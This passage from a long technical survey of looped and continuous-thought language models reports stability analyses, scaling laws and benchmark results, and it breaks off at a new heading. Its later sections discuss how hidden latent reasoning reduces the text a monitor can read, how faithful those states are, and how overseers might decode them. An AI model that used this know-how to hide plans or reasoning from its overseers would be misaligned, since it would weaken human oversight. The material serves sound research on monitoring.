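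According to Blayney and colleagues, a loop's stability depends partly on the factor by which each update multiplies the old state. With a factor of 0.5, as in the halving unit, disturbances fade, but with a factor of 1 they persist and new contributions accumulate. When the state consists of many numbers, a matrix replaces the single factor, and the size of its largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, plays the same role. This analysis applies to Parcae and the converted Llama but not to Ouro or Huginn, which normalise the state itself, so it doesn't explain Ouro's drop.

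Blayney and colleagues tested the effect on small versions of Parcae in which they could set the factor directly. Training used about 8 passes on average and never more than 16. With a factor of 0.25, the model's predictions stayed consistent when it ran for longer, but with a factor of 1, its hidden state kept growing and its predictions got worse.

Feeding in the prompt on every pass makes stability easier to achieve. In untrained networks, Blayney and colleagues found no arrangement that was stable without it, though Ouro's normalisation was unstable even with it. Feeding in the prompt repeatedly also seems to protect a model against disturbance. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times as large as the starting state, Ouro produced broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large left Huginn mostly unaffected. This test favours Huginn, because Ouro's starting state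 is the prompt itself and Huginn's is already random.

Yang and colleagues studied where to normalise by training a single repeated layer to add four-digit numbers. When the layer added its result to the state without normalising the sum, the state grew until accuracy collapsed. Normalising the sum kept the state bounded, but the state settled on useless values. Extra opening and closing layers made little difference, though the repeated layer received the input only at the start. Randomly varying the number of passes during training helped considerably in one of the arrangements.

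Their remedy, STARS, combines random numbers of passes with a penalty on the spectral radius of the whole update. Calculating that radius exactly for a large model would take far too much computation, so the training program estimates how much one pass magnifies a tiny change to the state, and penalises updates that magnify it too much. With STARS, the same Ouro model's drop on GSM8K shrank from 20.47% to 8.26%, and its best score rose by 4.01%. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) instead uses a gate initially biased towards leaving the state unchanged.

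Stability doesn't guarantee that extra passes are useful. Huginn scored 37.9% on ARC-Challenge with 32 passes and 37.4% with 1,024 passes (4,100 layers). Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it. Once a state stops changing, further passes only reproduce it, so running the loop longer won't solve a problem that needs more steps than the model took to settle.

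## Ouro and Koi: how much a loop is worth

Each pass through Huginn's core takes about as much computation as running four new layers. A developer could instead use that computation for a larger ordinary model or more training text, so a loop is worth using only if it helps more than those alternatives. Ouro and Koi, two families of looped models, and several scaling laws from 2026 help show when it does.

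### Ouro's learned exit

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. One version has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run their whole stack of layers up to four times. Training began with eight loops but became unstable, so the team switched to four after 3 trillion tokens.

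After each loop, a small extra output called the exit gate estimates the probability λ of stopping there, given that the model hasn't already stopped. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1))

For example, gate values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 give these probabilities:

| Loop | Gate value | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
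| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | (last loop) | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The software stops looping when the running total reaches a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 gives two loops and a threshold of 0.9 gives three. An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

During training, Ouro predicts the next token after every loop, and the training program minimises

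Σ p(t) × L(t) − β × H(p)

where L(t) is the prediction error after loop t and H(p) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. Later loops usually predict better, so the first term alone would push nearly all the probability onto the fourth loop, and the earlier exits would get little training. Entropy is 0 when one loop has all the probability and reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when all four are equally likely. Subtracting it therefore rewards the model for using a range of depths. The constant β, which sets the size of this reward, was 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

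A further stage trains only the gate, so that it continues when another loop would lower the error by more than a small amount. Ouro then scored about 66% on the exam questions in MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.35% with all four. A simpler rule, which stops once the hidden state barely changes, scored within one or two points of the trained gate at moderate depths.

Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with ordinary models two to three times its size. The table shows some of their results for the base models, before the final training for long written reasoning.

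| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro does best on reasoning and mathematics, but these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the loop. The Qwen3 models were trained on nearly five times as many tokens, and Ouro's last pretraining stage included a large collection of questions with worked answers. With four loops, the smaller Ouro does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion weights. It uses less memory than Qwen3 4B, but no less computation.

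### Storing facts and combining them

To find out what the loops improve, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Each biography gave a name and facts such as a birth date, university and employer. Not counting the name, it contained about 47.6 bits of information. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, 10 million weights can hold the facts about roughly 420,000 people, no matter how many times the model reuses the weights.

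Another task required the models to combine facts by evaluating nested arithmetic expressions in one go, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For example, (5 × 7) + 3 is 38, so the answer is 15. The table gives accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
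| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 different layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The three-layer loop beat the 12-layer network despite having a quarter as many layer weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights narrows the search during training, because an ordinary network has to learn the same operation separately at each depth. Looped models also needed fewer training examples on questions that chain three facts together, such as who the teacher of someone's instructor is.

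The pattern in MMLU is similar but less clear. Going from one loop to four raised the 1.4-billion-weight model's score from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics and only from 36% to 39% on global facts. But its score on high-school psychology, which depends heavily on recall, also rose from 42% to 84%, while its score on abstract algebra rose only from 27% to 36%. A model trained to finish in four loops may be poor at expressing any answer after one, so some of these gains may not come from reasoning.

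### What to hold equal

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues compared a block of k layers run L times with two ordinary networks, one with k layers and one with kL layers. They used three artificial tasks: adding 32 three-digit numbers, following a chain of 32 references through a string of letters, and solving symbolic versions of school maths problems. The kL-layer network had 12 layers for the first task, 6 for the second and 8 for the third.

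| Network | Addition | Chain of references | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped to full depth | 99.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| Different layers, full depth | 100.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

These tasks need depth but few distinct weights. In the earlier comparison with 24 distinct layers, the looped language models reasoned better than their weaker text prediction would suggest, but they recalled facts less well. A training penalty that made different layers more alike produced a similar advantage in reasoning without worsening text prediction, so part of the benefit may come from doing similar operations at each depth, which doesn't require a loop.

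Whether a loop is worth the extra computation depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. Training is commonly estimated to take six arithmetic operations per token each time the network uses a weight, so training N weights for L loops on D tokens takes about 6 × N × L × D operations. Suppose a looped model has 1 billion weights, all of them in the loop, and trains with four loops on 100 billion tokens. Three ordinary models are natural comparisons.

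| Ordinary rival with equal... | Weights | Training tokens | Training computation | Computation per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and text | 1 billion | 100 billion | One quarter | One quarter |
| Depth and text | 4 billion | 100 billion | Equal | Equal |
| Weights and training computation | 1 billion | 400 billion | Equal | One quarter |

The equal-weights comparison is useful when choosing a model for a phone with little memory, but it gives the looped model four times the computation, so Gao and colleagues also want comparisons at equal training computation. The model without loops can use that computation for more layers or for training on more text, and the two choices can give different results.

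### Scaling laws for loops

*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) described the looped models that were compared with the attractor model. On the CORE benchmarks, a Parcae model with 770 million weights nearly matched an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion.

They then fixed the number of weights and the total training computation, and varied how much of the computation went to loops and how much to extra text. At 140 million weights, the unlooped model had the better CORE score at three of the four smallest budgets, but the looped model scored higher at the two largest (14.6 to 13.0 and 16.2 to 15.0). At 370 million weights, the unlooped model scored higher at the smallest budget (16.8 to 15.2), the two tied at the next, and the looped model scored higher at the largest (20.1 to 18.1). It seems that a small model eventually gains little from more text, and loops then become the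 better use of computation.

The best number of loops grew roughly as C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78, where C is the training computation. With twice the computation, the best model would therefore use about 1.3 times as many loops and 1.7 times as many tokens. Adding loops after training helped much less, and the gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training. Prairie and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models.

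Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, instead compared models of equal depth. Each of their main models ran 20 layers in total, but the looped ones reused a shared block two, four or eight times. From 116 training runs, they fitted the formula

loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N_once counts the weights used once, N_loop counts those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much repeating a block helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would reduce the loss as much as using four different blocks, while if φ were 0, the repetitions would not reduce it any further.

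The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four loops are therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks, but they take as much computation as four. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million weights performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it takes as much computation as training an ordinary one with a billion. The gap was similar in a larger test, which used about 20 times the computation of the biggest run in the fit.

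These results are consistent with Parcae's. Loops can be the best way to use more computation when memory limits the number of weights, but layers with their own weights predict text better if there is enough memory to store them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared a model that looped about 1.3 billion weights four times with an ordinary model of the same depth. The ordinary model scored an average of 2.5 percentage points higher on six benchmarks. Without this result, their main comparison, with models two to three times larger, is easy to misread.

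φ also depends on the design. Backpropagating through only the later loops, as in the training of Huginn and Parcae, lowered φ to 0.38, but the saved computation allowed training on more text and improved the overall loss. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel versions of the hidden state between loops and mix them, raised φ to 0.65. With hyperconnections, a model with two loops sometimes matched or beat the ordinary model.

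It is less clear whether an unlooped model is also better at reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on maths word problems or simple reasoning tasks, and call the question unresolved. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) makes a stronger claim than they do, citing their work as evidence that looping brings no reasoning advantage at equal depth. Saunshi and colleagues' results suggest that looping does help, but because the evidence conflicts, a developer can't yet count on loops to improve reasoning more than new layers would.

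*SMELT* (2026) tests loops in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small networks and each token uses only a few of them. Developers can therefore set total weights and computation per token separately. *SMELT* loops the middle half of the layers twice while closely matching an unlooped model in computation per token, total weights and KV cache. Across sizes up to 54 billion weights, the looped design needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach the same loss, and the advantage was largest on code. This is the best evidence for loops so far, because many frontier models already use mixtures of experts, but it only supports looping part of the network twice.

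### Koi-4B

*One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, October 2026) presents Koi-4B, an NVIDIA model with about 4 billion weights. Koi has 14 opening layers, a core of 24 layers that repeats, and 14 closing layers, and it mixes attention with recurrent layers. Users can choose from one to four loops for each request.

Earlier looped models did badly when limited to one loop. Ladhak and colleagues call this the "one-loop tax", because it forces a developer who wants fast answers to train a separate ordinary model. Their method replaces the old state s with

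s + β × (r − s)

where r is the core's output and β is a learned step size for each token and each number in the state. If s is 2, r is 6 and β is 0.25, the new state is 3. Each training update also combines examples run with one loop and examples run with more, so that learning to use extra loops doesn't damage the one-loop model. Finally, the core receives the loop number and the total number of loops, so it can behave differently on each pass.

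They tested the first two of these changes against an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same trillion tokens. With one loop, the looped version averaged 65.13 on ten tests, compared with 65.65 for the ordinary model. With four loops, the looped version gained 7.25 points. But the ordinary model did less computation per token than the four-loop version, and they didn't test whether a larger ordinary model would have used that computation better.

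Koi-4B itself was trained on 7 trillion tokens, with the number of loops varying during the second half. NVIDIA estimated its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and work as an agent.

| Loops | Layers run per token | Estimated index score | Change in output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 18 | |
| 2 | 76 | 26 | −21.8% |
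| 3 | 100 | 28 | −29.5% |
| 4 | 124 | 29 | −32.7% |

Koi matched Qwen3.5-4B with one loop, and with four it scored three points above Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has about 6.5 times as many weights. These scores come from NVIDIA's own tests, and the company didn't train an ordinary version of Koi for comparison. Within the same model, though, adding loops made a large difference. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 71.9% on LiveCodeBench programming problems and from 59.9% to 72.8% on graduate-level science questions. On a test of factual knowledge, it rose only from 8.1% to 9.3%, as expected from Ouro's biography experiment.

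Shorter answers offset part of the time that looping adds. With two loops, each token takes 1.36 times as long to produce, but responses have about 22% fewer tokens, so a response takes only about 6% longer. With four loops, it takes about 40% longer. Two loops bring 8 of the 11 index points gained, so they look like the best tradeoff between score and speed for most requests.

### Adding loops to an existing model

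Developers can add loops to a model that was trained without them. Ladhak and colleagues describe how McLeish and colleagues converted finished transformers by gradually raising the number of loops during further training. Bae and colleagues instead shared one block across depths and added small corrections for each depth. Another group looped the layers of a finished model without further training, using small steps to limit the disturbance.

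Ladhak and colleagues' own method prepares the architecture for loops but runs it only once per token for most of training. In a test model with half a billion weights, varying the number of loops from the start took 79% more computation than ordinary training. Waiting until the last quarter of training to do this reduced the extra computation to 20% and kept 84% of the improvement from five loops. The late start gave better results than varying the loops throughout when they also introduced the loop-number signal at that point. At the switch, the method sets the added parts to zero, so extra loops initially leave the state unchanged and can't damage the model.

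In the same tests, a model trained for only one depth did slightly better at that depth than a model that works at several depths, but it got worse at every other depth.

Memory is a smaller obstacle than it was. Sharing the KV cache between loops, as Huginn does, shrinks Koi's cache from 7.5 to 3.0 GiB for a 128,000-token request and lowers its score by at most about 3 points on any test. Ouro can share its cache in much the same way while generating text, and its school maths scores hardly drop, but it needs separate cache entries for each loop when it reads the prompt.

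### Safety and faithfulness in Ouro

Zhu and colleagues claim that loops make Ouro safer. They gave it 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Responses became safer as the number of loops increased, even from five to eight, where Ouro's scores on ordinary tests fell. The hidden states for harmful and harmless questions also became easier to tell apart with more loops.

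With four loops, the smaller Ouro reasoning model received the worst rating on 0.9% of requests and the larger one on 0.3%. These rates correspond to about three responses and one response, too few to rank the models. The test measures only whether the final text complies with an openly harmful request. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, nobody had tested whether a looped model still behaves safely after its hidden state is disturbed.

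Ouro's developers also claim that its hidden reasoning is more faithful than a written chain of thought, meaning that it determines the answer. They asked the model whether pairs of Quora questions meant the same thing, and recorded its answer after each loop. Out of 1,000 pairs, the answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 551, and those after loops 3 and 4 on only 361. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict Qwen3-4B-Thinking's final answer almost perfectly from its internal values. They interpret this as a sign that its written reasoning hardly mattered.

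The changing answers show that later loops affect the result. But 36% agreement looks more like a shift in the model's default answer than careful reconsideration, since even two independent coin flips would agree on a yes-or-no question about half the time. Zhu and colleagues also didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the answer changed, though their own definition of faithfulness requires this test. Even if a computation determines the answer, a person may learn nothing from it about the reasons for that answer.

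They also suggest screening an early loop's prediction for harmful content before the user sees the final text. This would work best if early and late predictions usually agree, but their argument for faithfulness relies on the two differing. The predictions could agree on some tasks and differ on others, so an overseer would need to know on which tasks they agree before relying on the screen.

Hidden states can still be useful to a monitor. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on a looped model's hidden states to predict whether its answer would be correct. A language model that read only the written tokens predicted correctness about as well across questions, so much of the signal was also in the text. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for models that write less.

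### Less text to read

At four loops, Koi runs 124 layers between written tokens instead of 52 and produces about a third less text for a monitor to read. Over a whole response, it still does roughly 1.6 times as much layer computation.

Ladhak and colleagues say the shorter output is consistent with hidden depth replacing written reasoning. The output could also be shorter because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and so writes fewer corrections. Token counts can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters for oversight. A monitor would lose little without the repetition and failed attempts, but it could miss what it is looking for if the model stops writing out the steps where it weighs what to do.

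Being able to set the number of loops gives operators some control. They could allow four loops for a coding puzzle, whose answer they can test, and only one for an agent with access to sensitive systems. They could also rerun a suspicious request with one loop to get a longer transcript. But that transcript would come from a weaker computation and might not match what the model did with four loops.

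A cap on loops also doesn't fully limit hidden computation. When Koi shares its cache between loops, hidden steps can build up from one token to the next, as in Huginn, even if no token gets more than four loops.

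## Continuous thought: feeding back vectors instead of words

Huginn and Koi repeat their layers before each word, but they still output the word and take it as their next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at Meta to take its own last hidden state as its next input instead. This method, called Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), lets the model run several forward passes in a row without choosing a token.

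### Replacing written steps

Normally, a transformer's first layer receives the vector for the token the model has just written. The last layer's hidden state is a vector of the same length, so Coconut can feed it back to the first layer instead. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. A marker after the question starts this loop, and a second marker ends it after a fixed number of thoughts. The model then writes its answer in words.

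A model that has only received words has to learn to use these vectors, so training replaces the written steps with them in stages. Suppose Carmen spends 10 minutes on each crossword and 5 on each sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. If two continuous thoughts replace each written step, the training examples change as follows.

| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
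| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts |

Training measures errors only on the remaining text, so the thoughts don't have to encode the steps they replaced as long as they help the model predict what comes next.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school maths and two logic tasks. ProsQA, the harder logic task, gives a list of invented facts such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Many chains of facts lead to dead ends. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

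| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (logic with dead ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut trained without stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, but no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Same stages, with identical blank tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

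In maths, Coconut got two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning while generating a third as many tokens. On ProsQA, it did far better than written reasoning.

### Does Coconut search?

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result as a kind of search. A vector might represent several categories at once, whereas a written step has to name one. To test this, they made the model switch to words partway through. In one example, after the first thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability of the four possible next steps, 0.33. After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different one of the four. The model had apparently kept more than one path open, as in a breadth-first search, which advances along all paths together.

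The last two rows of the table are a problem for this explanation, because the model did almost as well on ProsQA without thoughts. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from models that had already learned to use them. GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA with or without them, and three other models lost at most one point. When the researchers decoded the thoughts, the final answer dominated from the start, whereas a model with written steps first favoured the next link in the chain. Coconut seems to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from thought to thought.

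In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Coconut and CODI. CODI is a related method that also trains a hidden state to match one in a model with written steps. They trained models that could answer directly, with written steps, or with continuous thoughts. On both logic tasks, accuracy with direct answers was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with continuous thoughts. The high ProsQA scores therefore probably come from training on written solutions, which the original direct-answer model did not get.

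Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a simpler version of ProsQA. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them, and these thoughts did give weight to several possible next links. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining makes a model settle on one word in its last layers, and that this tendency survives fine-tuning. But *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that a different fine-tuning method, which builds thoughts from mixtures of word vectors, produces thoughts that combine several chains of reasoning, so the tendency may depend on the training method.

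### Why training is slow

A standard transformer can train on all the words of a written solution in parallel because they are already in the training data. Coconut can't do this with continuous thoughts, because the model must compute each one before using it as input for the next. Training with n thoughts therefore takes n + 1 forward passes, one after another. The KV cache avoids repeated work but doesn't let the passes run in parallel.

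During training, the error signal from the answer reaches the first thought only by passing back through all the later ones, as in backpropagation through time. Coconut is in effect a recurrent network that runs a whole transformer at each step. With 12 layers and six thoughts, the signal passes through as many as 84 layers.

Adding more thoughts can also make the model fail. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that Coconut's accuracy on school maths generally rose as they increased the number of thoughts from one to four, then fell to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the thoughts had become nearly identical, mostly encoding numbers and losing operators such as + and −. To prevent this, they added a second model, used only in training, that has to write out each step from the corresponding thought alone. This raised Coconut's score with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly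 above the 42.7% for written steps, and training stayed stable with 8 or 16 thoughts.

### Parallel vectors and random words

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, worked out which problems favour each kind of reasoning. Their term "latent thought" covers both Coconut and looped transformers. Consider this calculation:

(2 + 3) × (4 + 1) + (6 − 2) × (5 − 3)

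A calculation might have seven operations in three layers: four sums and differences, then two products, then a final sum. A written chain that records one result at a time takes seven steps. Latent thought takes three if the hidden state is large enough to hold all the results of a layer at once. In general, the number of written steps grows with the number of operations, while the number of hidden iterations grows with the number of layers.

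TCᵏ is the version of TC0 whose circuit depth can grow in proportion to (log n)ᵏ. Latent thought with about (log n)ᵏ iterations solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of written tokens solves only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof divides the tokens into groups of about log n. Li and colleagues showed that a chain that short fits in a constant-depth circuit, so each group adds only constant depth. If TCᵏ and TCᵏ⁻¹ differ, which nobody has proved, latent thought is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

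The result depends on the network's width. Coconut's single vector has to hold a whole layer of results, so it must grow with the problem, but a real model's vectors have a fixed size. This fits Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that wider vectors helped the models they trained from scratch much more than extra layers did. Xu and Sato also count steps rather than total computation, and one pass over a whole text takes far more arithmetic than writing one token.

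Their experiments used looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut.

| Task | Looped transformer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Graph connectivity, 32 points | 99.0% with 6 loops | 88.2% with 32 steps, 100% with 64 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Fewest edits to turn one string into another | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

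Loops needed many fewer iterations on the first three tasks. On the last, written steps eventually did better.

Written reasoning has a different advantage because it can use random choices. Suppose we want to know roughly how many settings of 50 yes-or-no switches satisfy some rule. The roughly 10¹⁵ settings are too many to check, but a program can try a random sample and measure what share of them work. A language model can do the same in writing, because it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and later steps can read the choice. Coconut's thoughts involve no random choice, so the same question always produces the same thoughts. Huginn's starting state is random, but its training encourages it to reach the same prediction from any start.

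Xu and Sato prove that sampled text can approximate some counts that latent thought cannot, even with polynomially many iterations. They assume that some counting problems have efficient random approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. Many complexity theorists suspect that every efficient randomised method has an efficient deterministic counterpart, and if a strong form of this conjecture is true, the assumption is false. But some of these methods have no known deterministic replacement, so randomness is still useful in practice. When Xu and Sato asked for random valid colourings of a graph, written reasoning covered the possibilities fairly evenly, while the looped model repeatedly produced a smaller set.

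### The gap in larger models

Continuous thoughts matched written steps on GPT-2 but fell behind on larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduced a method called LOTUS to close this gap. The table gives scores on GSM8K.

| Base model | Written steps | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
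| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

Coconut produces its thoughts one after another. LOTUS is a parallel method, the term *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses for methods that refine all the thoughts together. For the Llama models, LOTUS places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each step of the solution. The whole model then processes them in six rounds, each starting from the previous round's results. During training, each position must predict one token of the written solution through the model's ordinary output step. The number of rounds stays at six however many tokens the solution contains, so training no longer needs a separate pass for every thought.

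The score depends on both the word targets and the number of rounds. The 3-billion-weight model scored 63.3% without the word targets. Versions trained with two and four rounds scored 14.6% and 52.6%, respectively. Adding a seventh round to the finished model lowered its score slightly, to 69.3%, so running the loop for longer than in training didn't help.

LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to reason through each problem, compared with 339 for written equations. When the written solutions used full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with almost equal accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%).

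The gap has closed only for short maths problems. About 99% of GSM8K solutions fit in six steps, and LOTUS has to write out the rest of any longer solution in words. It also needs a written solution for every training problem. Frontier models learn much of their reasoning by reinforcement learning, often on problems without written solutions, and may write thousands of tokens per answer. LOTUS hasn't been shown to replace that kind of reasoning.

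### Keeping the words and adding a vector

The full-bandwidth transformer, from Microsoft, keeps writing words but sends a vector along with each one. The next input combines the token's own vector, e, with the top hidden state from the previous position, h:

input = (W₁h) × σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ turns each number in W₂e into a value between 0 and 1. The multiplication is done number by number, so the hidden state supplies the content and the word controls how much of each part is kept.

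Exact training would have to process the text one token at a time, so *Full-bandwidth transformer* approximates it with a few passes that each process all tokens in parallel. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, every position receives the previous position's hidden state from the first pass, and a third pass repeats this with the states from the second. With three passes, a state can influence inputs up to two tokens later.

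This loop must stay stable over thousands of tokens. When 75% of training batches used one pass and 25% used two, the hidden states became unstable when the loop ran for longer. Switching 3% of all batches from two passes to three kept the states stable even over 1,000 passes. It is unclear why so few three-pass batches are enough.

The largest test used models with a billion weights. The table shows percentage scores after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The programming tests allow three attempts per problem.

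| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback on | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

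The two middle columns use the same weights, so the feedback itself added between 0.7 and 3.6 points. The comparison is fair because, with the feedback off, the model performed about as well as the ordinary one trained on the same text. The extra passes meant that pretraining took about 1.5 times as much computation, but the model still beat the trillion-token one in maths with less training computation, though it did worse in programming.

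Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions when the feedback was on. The effect was weaker afterwards, perhaps because the tuning examples came from ordinary written reasoning. *Full-bandwidth transformer* suggests that training the model on its own solutions might keep them short. A successor, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), also passes the outputs of individual parts of the layers to the next token.

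### Turning thoughts back into words

Coconut produces no sentences between the question and the answer for an overseer to flag or alter. The full-bandwidth transformer still writes its steps, but the vector passed along with them can carry a plan that doesn't appear in the text, and its developers warn that this makes monitoring harder. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a middle course in which one written token stands for several hidden steps. The more steps each token covers, the less of the reasoning a person can read.

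Overseers would then have to decode the vectors. The simplest method is the logit lens, which turns each thought into a ranked list of words. Lu and colleagues also used it on Huginn. For the problem about Carmen's puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found 30, then 40, then 70 at the top of successive lists from a Coconut model. They then searched for complete solutions across the GSM8K test set, using the top ten words for each thought. In correctly answered problems, they found a known valid solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Solutions taken from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the length of the lists doesn't explain the matches.

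For these figures, the search could also take numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their thoughts mostly held intermediate results. The search also had to ignore operators, because the thoughts rarely encoded them.

An overseer usually doesn't have a correct solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe guessed which calculation could have produced each decoded number. They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected. With GPT-2 as the base model, they confirmed a full solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. They confirmed far fewer for wrong answers, so failing to decode a solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong. With the larger Llama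 model, Coconut's confirmation rate was as much as 49 percentage points lower.

LOTUS is easier to read because training ties each position to a word. Its top-ranked words matched 70.9% of the tokens in the written solutions. The lists of top-ranked words sometimes also included numbers from a different valid solution that was absent from its training data. But LOTUS produces its answer from the full vectors, which could also carry information missing from the decoded words.

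Saved text may be enough to recover the hidden states of a full-bandwidth model. In a test on four maths solutions, three parallel passes over the text rebuilt the KV cache to within about 1.2%, and the rebuilt cache gave the same most likely next token as the original 99.88% of the time. An investigator with access to the weights could then examine the states behind an old conversation without having stored them, though interpreting them would still be difficult.

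Decoding has so far succeeded only on arithmetic, where the expected steps are short and easy to recognise. A motive or a plan to deceive has no standard form. The models also learned from written solutions, which made their vectors more likely to resemble words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same decoding methods may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning during pretraining.

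## Opaque serial depth: a measure of reasoning that cannot be read

Opaque serial depth is the longest run of dependent operations a system can do without passing through something people can read. It lets overseers put an upper limit on how much a model could compute between written words, even though they can't yet count on reading that computation. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined it in March 2026, and Redwood Research first published a more specific version in September. It is more informative than knowing whether a model contains a loop, because some loops add little hidden computation and others remove any fixed limit on it.

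### Counting the operations

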